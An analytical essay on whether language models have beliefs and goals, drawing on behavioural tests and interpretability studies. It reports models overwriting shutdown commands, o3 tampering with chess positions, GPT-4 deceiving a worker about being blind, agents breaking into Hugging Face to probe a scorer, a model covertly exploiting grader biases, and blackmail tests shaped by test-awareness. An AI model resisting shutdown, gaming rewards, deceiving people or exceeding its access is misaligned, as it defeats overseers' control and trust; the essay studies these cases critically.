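On one popular view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent was disposed to do what would make the party a success, so on this view it wanted the party. It also wanted the party on Davidson's and Dennett's accounts, because without this goal little would connect its many conversations. Fodor requires inner states that have meaning, cause behaviour and roughly follow the generalisations of commonsense psychology. The sentences in the agent's memory meet these requirements, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent's language of thought is English. The sentences also fit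 Lewis's definitions, because the programmers designed them to play the roles of beliefs and desires.

Some theories give a different answer. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline case of a believer. Others think wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, which an agent that feels nothing could not do. Still others define mental states by what scientists discover about human minds, and a language agent may work too differently to qualify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief and desire depend on consciousness. They say that if aliens arrived on Earth, we could know the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they felt anything.

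A butler whose employer tells him to organise a party gets his goal from someone else, but we still explain his phone calls by it. So the fact that the researchers wrote the party into the agent's description does not show that only they wanted it, even though Weber looked for a clock's purpose in the people who made it. A better reason for caution is that a sentence in a file is a desire only if it affects the agent's behaviour as a desire would. If the researchers deleted the line about the party and the agent sent out invitations anyway, the line would not explain the invitations. This argument from written records also does not apply to a language model that has none.

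### A mind behind the words

Other researchers think people mostly project minds onto these systems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds. When a text is coherent, responds to what we said or expresses emotion, we get a strong impression that someone is behind it. They call this impression "linguistic pareidolia" when it is stronger than the evidence justifies.

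People already credited ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, with understanding on the basis of superficial cues. One explanation is that evolution favored seeing agents too often, because mistaking a bush for a predator does an animal little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal. Until recently, it was also reasonable to take a varied conversation as a sign of thought, because only people could hold one. Grammar may contribute too, because the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as a speaker.

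The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object that the impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with today's language models. Freire and colleagues reply that language models also get less accurate in long conversations, and that a better performance might only make the illusion stronger. The second point is true, but it would apply to any conversation, however impressive. If no performance could count as evidence of a mind, we would also have no reason to think other people have minds.

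Freire and colleagues explain why people would see minds in language models whether or not there are any, just as we see faces in both clouds and photographs. They do not claim that every such attribution is wrong. To tell whether a model has a mind, we need a test that does not depend on our impression of its words.

Following Dennett, Smith and colleagues suggest that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Someone who thinks a real belief requires more than this can still use the criterion to test whether talk of beliefs is useful.

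### One number behind sixteen answers

A man who thinks it will probably rain tomorrow should say so when asked, take his umbrella when he goes out, and accept a bet on rain at good odds. If we couldn't predict from his answer whether he would take the umbrella or the bet, there would be little point in saying he has a belief about the weather. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine language models for this kind of consistency.

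The study used 500 cases from each of three subjects. A model read the health records of real patients and had to judge whether each one had chronic kidney disease and should have a test. It also read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and had to judge whether a particular player was the werewolf. Finally, it read descriptions of social science experiments and had to judge which of two groups of participants would have the higher average result.

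Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a five-point scale. One asked for a simple decision, such as whether to vote against the player. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, and they came in groups of three that should all lead to the same answer. For example:

- Say yes if the probability is above 20 per cent.
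- Say yes or no, given that a wrong "no" costs four times as much as a wrong "yes".
- Accept or refuse a bet that wins four points if the thing is true and loses one point if it is false.

If p is the probability that the thing is true, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above 1/5. Someone who cares only about the average result should switch from "no" to "yes" at 20 per cent in all three versions. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking if p is above 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the switching points were about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

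For each case, they then estimated a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They did not assume that a model acts on z perfectly, only that it is more likely to say "yes" if z is higher. Their formula for the decisions amounts to

odds of "yes" = (odds of z / odds of t)^β

where the odds of z are z / (1 − z), t is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and β measures how sharply it switches. Suppose a model switches at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and its degree of belief is one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. The second odds are twice the first. If β is 1, the odds of "yes" are 2 to 1, so the model says "yes" about 67 per cent of the time. If β is 3, they are 8 to 1, and it says "yes" about 89 per cent of the time.

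Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and then tested it on new ones. They estimated z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured success partly by how often the predictions ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Smolin and Wilder ranked the models by capability, not age, but they also write that it is not necessarily useful to think of early language models as having beliefs.

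The most capable models remained predictable when the wording and the subject were both new. For example, the formula could predict their bets on werewolves after being fitted to their decisions about patients and experiments that did not involve bets. For the weaker models, such predictions were considerably worse than those for familiar wordings and subjects. The weaker models also responded differently to versions that should have been equivalent, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. The strongest model came closest to switching at the point its instructions specified. For the best models, asking the model directly for the probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

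This is good evidence that beliefs are a useful way to describe what capable models do in decisions of this kind. A hospital's risk calculator might also pass the test for kidney disease, but it could not play Werewolf. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not noticeably improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions.

The experiment provides much less evidence about goals, because the instructions stated what counted as a good result. Interpreting its results also requires assuming that a model which reports a high probability has a high degree of belief. This assumption excludes a model that believes the opposite and reverses all its answers, just as Davidson's principle of charity excludes the woodcutter who hates firewood. As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything.

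### When a new context changes the belief

A man who tells people in a pub that he is a pilot still knows that he is a plumber, and we can check this by following him to work. It is harder to check a language model's beliefs by following it from one context to another. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem while studying how to test deception detectors, tools meant to reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading someone. For such a test, researchers need examples in which they are sure that a model said something it did not believe.

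In one experiment, researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model. When users asked what it was, it said it was Qwen, and it was very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so the researchers do not think it was just obeying instructions. They suggest that the instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

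Another test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and knows of a security incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini replied with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, shows no expression and gives the President his word. The reply reads like a page from a thriller, and writing fiction is not deception, but a test that compares the reply with the facts in the instructions would count it as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who would write prompts from this collection of tests, it often said an AI safety researcher. After they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always described itself as Gemini again.

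A model's beliefs can shift without new instructions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on the reasoning that preceded them. Each model therefore had something like a general opinion about the case, which it adjusted while reasoning, as people do.

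A belief can explain an agent's behavior even if it doesn't last long. If the woodcutter believes for only ten minutes that the stove is empty, that still explains why he goes to the shed. Similarly, we can explain what Gemini writes in one conversation by saying that it takes itself to be Qwen, as long as we don't expect this to hold in the next conversation. Lies are harder to explain this way, because we have to know what the model believes while it is saying the opposite.

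Smith and colleagues think goals are harder still. If we know two of the three things an agent believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess what animals want, such as food or safety, and infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we are often unsure about both goals and beliefs. It is also unclear whether a goal is involved at all. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, a habit is more likely. In a conversation, a language model only produces words, so we cannot compare what it says with what it does. An agent that writes and runs software also takes actions that we can compare with its words.

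### Washoe and the water bird

In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". By 1978 many researchers thought they would soon be able to talk to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees in the African jungle. But when Terrace recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. He seemed to have simply learned to keep signing until he got one.

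In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) of the UK government's AI Security Institute see similar mistakes in research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. They do not deny that AI systems may scheme, but they object to relying on striking anecdotes, missing control groups, unclear theories, and claims about what models "know" or "intend" that go beyond the results.

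In a well-known anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker it had found online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat this seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. Another team reported that models often cheat at chess against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But the team also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, and a model might make such moves because it plays badly. Others showed that models can distinguish test conversations from ordinary ones, and concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with a program that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

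These criticisms are good reasons to reject particular attributions of beliefs and goals, but they do not show that we should stop attributing beliefs and goals altogether. Terrace and Summerfield et al. each replace one empathetic explanation with a simpler one. Terrace explains Nim's signing by saying that Nim wanted the orange, which still attributes a goal to him. Summerfield et al. often suggest that a model was just following instructions, which means that it was trying to do what it took the user to want.

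### Did the models want to survive?

In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and interrupted them with an order to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues report that the models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. Some people took this as evidence that the models wanted to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues think such tests may show only what happens when instructions conflict. In some of them, the model is told to solve as many problems as possible and also to let itself be shut down. They compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. Nobody would conclude that the model is dangerous if it wavered between the two desserts.

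Researchers at Google DeepMind tried removing the conflict. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade also tried different wordings on more models, and found that clearer instructions reduced interference but didn't stop it in every model. The models also tended to interfere more when the wording suggested that the shutdown would be permanent.

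Neither result settles the question alone, because there are more than two possible explanations. A model might care about finishing the problems and treat the shutdown as an obstacle. We can separate the explanations by asking what each would lead us to expect if someone changed the test:

| Change to the test | The model wants to keep running | The model wants to finish the problems | The model is unsure which instruction comes first |
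|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions say that shutdown comes first | It still interferes | It may still interfere | It stops interfering |
| The shutdown comes after the last problem | It still interferes | It does not interfere | It does not interfere |
| Instead of a shutdown, a script deletes the remaining problems | It leaves the script alone | It interferes | It sometimes interferes |

Confusion is the best explanation for the models that stopped interfering once the instructions were clear, and a wish to survive is a poor one. Confusion is not enough to explain the models that continued. They may have wanted to finish the task, or training may have given them a habit of getting round interruptions. The best evidence for a wish to survive is the effect of mentioning a permanent shutdown, but this evidence is weak. Stories about computers that refuse to be switched off are common, and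 a model may take the mention as a cue to play that part. The tests show that some models disobeyed a clear instruction, which matters for safety whatever the reason, but they do not show that any model wanted to survive.

Someone who blames the instructions also explains the behaviour by what the model was trying to do and how it understood its task. The two sides therefore disagree about which beliefs and goals to attribute to the model, as neighbours might about whether the woodcutter wants firewood or is trying to win a bet.

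### Seventy thousand messages

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their computer security skills. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' motive afterwards. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might guess.

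METR could draw on both what the agents did and what they wrote. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Historians seldom have such a complete record of a group's dealings.

Written reasoning is still imperfect evidence of a motive. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models frequently switched to that answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. A message to another agent is better evidence in one respect, because the other agent may act on it. If one agent asks how the scorer works and others then look, the question helps explain what they did, even if it does not express anyone's full motive. One could test METR's conclusion by repeating the exercise in a sealed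 environment, giving some agents a full description of the scorer at the start and others the answers. If METR is right, the description should do more than the answers to keep agents from looking further.

### Why the blue car stopped

Most people who explain what a machine does can't read its messages or study it in a laboratory. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animated videos of traffic and asked them about a blue car. Half read that the car was self-driving, and the rest read only that it was a car. They had to describe what it did and explain why it acted that way to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people rated the explanations, but not the descriptions.

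In one video, the car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. Raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to the explanation that it was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, but only about 2 to "It just followed the directions". Overall, they slightly preferred explanations of the car's reasons or of what influenced it to explanations of what would have changed its behaviour. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions. People also mentioned these unprompted, and 38 per cent of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to".

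Whether the writers thought the car drove itself made no detectable difference to what they wrote. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily attribute mental states to self-driving cars. However, the writers had read the car's destination, so they did not have to come up with the idea that it had a goal. The questions that asked raters to judge the explanations also always called the car self-driving, so the comparison covers only what people wrote, not how raters would judge explanations of a human driver.

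The ratings also measure whether people liked an explanation, which doesn't show whether it is correct. But engineers can check an explanation like "It stopped to let the pedestrians cross" because it implies that the car would have driven on if the crossing had been empty, and that it will start again once the pedestrians are across.

### Imagining oneself as the machine

We can attribute a goal to a system without imagining ourselves in its place, and a well-known warning about AI applies mainly to the imagining. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, recalled old science fiction magazines whose covers showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and did not ask why a creature with a different evolutionary history would agree.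 Yudkowsky argued that we predict other people by consulting our own brains, and that this goes wrong with minds that are not built like ours.

Someone who imagines being a language model that is about to be shut down will probably imagine dying, and will expect the model to resist because he would. His expectation reflects a fear of death that people inherited from ancestors who survived by avoiding danger, and a language model has no such ancestors. The researchers who changed the instructions didn't have to imagine being the model, because they could compare two explanations, a wish to survive and a wish to finish the problems, by looking at what the models did.

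Language models complicate the warning, because they learn from what people have written. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the training text contains many examples of people scheming to deceive others and gain power, which a model may copy. So we may be able to predict a model's words by imagining what a person would say in its place, and do so better than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But the prediction may fail as soon as the model takes on a different character, and it still needs checking.

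Yudkowsky's warning partly applies to attributing goals, because observers can only compare the goals they have thought of, and they may think of them by imagining what they themselves would want. For example, someone who imagines breaking into an examiner's office will think first of the answer key, and may never consider that the actual intruder wanted to know how the examiner gives marks.

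## What the inside of an AI system adds to the explanation

A physiologist can record from only a tiny share of the woodcutter's nerve cells, but the developers of a language model can read every number inside it. They can also stop the calculation halfway, change one number and resume. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so in a sense they already have a complete explanation of every answer. But that explanation consists of billions of multiplications and doesn't show which ones matter.

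Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. If it succeeds, people will be able to check an explanation such as "the model refused because it knew this was a test" against what happened inside the network. The evidence might confirm the explanation, correct it, or show that beliefs and goals had nothing to do with the behaviour.

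### Neurons, features and circuits

A reductive explanation needs units that the explainer accepts as basic, and researchers disagree about what those units are in a neural network. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in a series of layers. The last layer scores every possible next token.

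Neurons are the obvious units to study, because designers build the network out of them. Each neuron takes in numbers and outputs one number, its activation. But most neurons respond to many unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons.

Two neurons could represent three subjects. Suppose text about cats gives them the activations (1, 0), text about bridges (−0.5, 0.87) and text about taxes (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. As long as the text is about one subject at a time, we can identify it from the two activations together, but not always from the first alone, which is −0.5 for both bridges and taxes.

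Many researchers therefore treat such directions, which they call features, as the units of analysis. They often find them by training a second network, called a sparse auto-encoder, to rewrite each list of numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The longest list in the study had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were nonzero at a time. One entry responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its value, the model's replies kept returning to the bridge.

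Features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it is less clear what they are. Just under half of the 34 million features seemed to have a recognisable meaning, and Claude was the judge of that. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate feature. Only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own feature, and a larger auto-encoder might have found more, so the list of features depends partly on the auto-encoder's size. Labels can also mislead because, as Chalmers points out, a feature that is active when the model flatters people may reflect a habit of flattery without the model having the concept.

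A circuit is a group of parts that interact to produce a result. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They compare features to cells, but warn that a cell is clearly defined and a feature is not yet. To draw the circuits, they built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features replace the neurons. The substitute only approximates the model, and it does not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

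Physicists became confident that molecules exist partly because several independent ways of counting them gave similar numbers. Similarly, the case for features in AI systems would be stronger if researchers kept finding the same ones with different tools.

### Changing a part to see what happens

Since the circuits come from a substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and test them on the real model. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it may first identify the state as Texas. In the circuit, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

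When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something that was not a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this change should have made no difference. The researchers found signs of such a link, but the model also got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.

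The same kind of test can provide evidence about a goal. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, which suggests that the model was already aiming at a rhyme. The researchers had expected it to write one word after another and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a word such as "green" at the same point, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

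This supports the empathetic explanation, at least for these poems. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their tool misses some plans. It is also debatable whether such a plan is an intention. Friedman and Duede discuss an argument that it is not in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). According to this argument, an intention involves commitment, but a rejected rhyme can still influence the line. They answer that people also keep a plan B in mind, and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open.

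### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works along two paths at once:

- A rough path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- An exact path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5.

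The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. To learn what each feature does, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. If we plot these sums on a square, a feature for particular last digits shows up as a regular grid of points, and a feature for a rough total shows up as a diagonal band.

They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method. Its explanation was partly right, since the model did use a memorised result for 6 and 9, but it left out the rough estimate and included a carrying step that did not match anything in the circuit.

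Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections produced correct answers, and nothing in this process made the explanation match the method.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people's accounts of their own reasons often have a similar origin. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings in a row was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what made them choose, and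 instead infer it from common ideas about why people choose things.

The evidence about the model is more direct in that Lindsey and colleagues traced a single answer, while Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position influenced shoppers in general. However, the shoppers were wrong about why they chose, while the model was wrong only about how it calculated. "It was trying to give the correct sum" is still a good explanation of why it said 95, just as we can explain a cashier's answer without knowing how she adds. The example is a good reason to distrust models' reports about themselves, but not a reason to stop explaining models by their goals.

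### Reading beliefs and goals from the numbers

Chalmers proposes that researchers look inside AI systems for beliefs and goals as well as concepts. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active is not enough, because they would be active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Finding a whole statement is not enough either. A bank's AI system may represent that lenders often refuse loans to some group as something it believes or as something it is trying to bring about.

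He would like a program that keeps a running record of such states, which he calls thought logging. During a chess game, the record might show the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

The idea goes back to David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out what he believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers know nearly that much about a language model. They still lack a rule for working out its beliefs from the numbers inside it. Most philosophical theories explain what a state represents by what it varies with (information) or what it leads to (use). The tests suggested earlier for the number in Alice's head during the poker game rely on both.

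Some methods start by looking for information in a network. Researchers train a probe, a small separate program, to determine from the network's activations whether some statement is true. In a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, researchers used probes to identify which squares held black or white pieces, although the network had seen only lists of moves. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. This makes it more likely that the network was using the information to choose its moves, and did not merely contain it.

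Other methods start by finding which parts of a model it uses to produce an answer. Researchers found a middle layer in one language model that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model said "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which a person who believed the tower was in Rome could easily do.

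Both methods can check only statements that researchers chose in advance, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

### Four conditions for a belief

Friedman and Duede take up four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for counting an internal state as a belief:

1. Accuracy: such states are mostly true where we would expect the system to know the truth.
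2. Coherence: they fit together. A system that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also deny that it is in Paris.
3. Uniformity: the system represents truth in the same way whether the subject is cities or chemistry.
4. Use: the states guide what the system does.

Researchers have looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found truth in general. Later studies of large models found a direction that also separates true from false statements on new subjects, and a second that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede report no consensus on whether language models have beliefs.

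Friedman and Duede argue that a state might meet all these conditions and still not be a belief about what is true. Most true statements are also widely believed by experts, so a probe for truth may have found expert opinion instead. The system may also accept a statement without believing it. Suppose a treasurer plans next year's budget as if a grant will not come, although she thinks it probably will. Her assumption guides her planning, fits with her other assumptions and may turn out to be true. To find out that she doesn't believe it, we would have to see what she does when less depends on being cautious, or when she gets new evidence about the grant. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too crude to detect this difference, and that researchers need to watch how a model behaves in many kinds of conversation, with different tools and different stakes.

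They take support from a 2017 article by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. In one of its examples, to study how certain fish respond to electrical signals, researchers applied the signals to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces signals confined to a small area. When they tried such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

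This is a convincing case against interpreting internals without studying behaviour. But behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent believes either, and researchers can vary the stakes while monitoring the model's internals. If raising the stakes changes the model's plan but not its internal estimate of the chance of getting a grant, that suggests the model has only accepted the pessimistic assumption, without believing it. Friedman and Duede allow for combining the two kinds of evidence, although they expect internals to provide the smaller part of the explanation.

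### Words a model could say

A more recent Anthropic study looked for concepts that a model is not mentioning but could mention. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in the numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, for the current token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

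J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

Here h is the model's list of numbers for a token. If we multiply h by J and convert the result into word scores, we get a ranking of the words that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 70 per cent of the time. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a larger model, Opus 4.5, showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Those are the steps a person would give, so a model's internal steps sometimes match the textbook method.

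In another experiment, researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When they asked what language a passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

It is hard to say what the model believed about the passage after the swap. The altered state guided its answers to questions but not its writing, so the state met the condition of use in some tasks but not in others. People can also act on information that they can't report. A fast typist may be unable to say which letter is to the left of B, although she can type that letter at once. Something similar might explain the model's false account of how it adds, if it uses the features that estimate the sum but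 cannot report them.

The study's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. Outside experts questioned the work before publication, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their queries.

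The method also found traces of a goal. Other researchers had trained a model to believe that the programs grading its answers have biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to satisfy these biases without telling users. Just before this model answered, "reward" and "bias" were among the method's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" In a comparison model without this training, neither word appeared for any of the prompts.

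But a ranked list doesn't show how its words fit together. "Reward" and "bias" could be part of a goal of pleasing the graders or a belief about how the graders work. Chalmers wants researchers to draw this distinction, but the list doesn't show which one applies. If removing the two words stopped the model from adding chocolate to recipes, that would be some evidence that they help cause the behavior.

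Emotions raise a similar difficulty. In one safety test, a model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, and the word "panic" appeared inside the model at the moment it made that decision. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Sofroniew and others, which found that models represent an emotion the same way whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the AI assistant. So finding "panic" inside a model does not by itself show whose panic it is.

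### What a circuit leaves out and what a goal leaves out

The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a list of scientific references, where the model was about to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped predict the minute at which a measurement would end.

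An engineer who knew only about this feature could explain why the next number ended in 5, but not whether the model was doing a sum, dating an article or timing an observation. To find out, she would have to trace how the model recognised the list as a list of references, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

Chalmers thinks that even a complete account of the calculation would be too long for people to follow, would miss what different cases have in common, and could predict what the system does without explaining why. He grants that it might often predict better than an account in terms of goals. A reductionist such as Kim could answer that a complete account leaves nothing out, so the goal must be in it somewhere. In the poem, for example, researchers found the planned word by tracing a circuit. But they could recognise it as a plan only because they already knew what plans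 do. So an account of the parts can include a goal without anyone noticing that it is a goal.

An explanation by goals can also fit everything a system has done so far and then fail when conditions change. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 handle email at an invented company, where it learned that an executive who planned to shut it down that day was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and an observer might explain this by saying that it thinks blackmail is wrong. But inside the model, words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

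It still declined in the other 167, usually on ethical grounds, so the observer's explanation was mostly right. In some runs, though, recognising the test seems to have affected whether it declined. The internal evidence led to a corrected explanation, which was still based on beliefs and goals.

To replace such explanations altogether, researchers would have to find something else. Take the models that interfered with their own shutdown while solving maths problems, and suppose somebody explains this by saying that they wanted to finish the task. Different findings would favour different conclusions:

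| What researchers might find inside | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| One state represents the unfinished task in many situations, and changing it changes what the model does in all of them | The goal is real, and researchers have identified it with an internal state, as Lewis and Kim would expect |
| Different models use quite different circuits, but all of them stop interfering once the task is done | The goal explains what the models have in common, as Fodor and Dennett would expect |
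| A small circuit responds to the wording of the shutdown order, whether or not any task is left | The model has a habit, and the circuit explains the interference better than the goal |

For beliefs, researchers could start with the single number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's sixteen answers about each case. They could look for an internal state that rises and falls with this number, raise that state artificially, and ask all sixteen questions again. If every answer shifted as the number predicts, there would be a good case that the state is the model's degree of belief. If the model's stated probabilities went up but its bets stayed the same, the number would be a useful summary of several states, with no single state corresponding to it.
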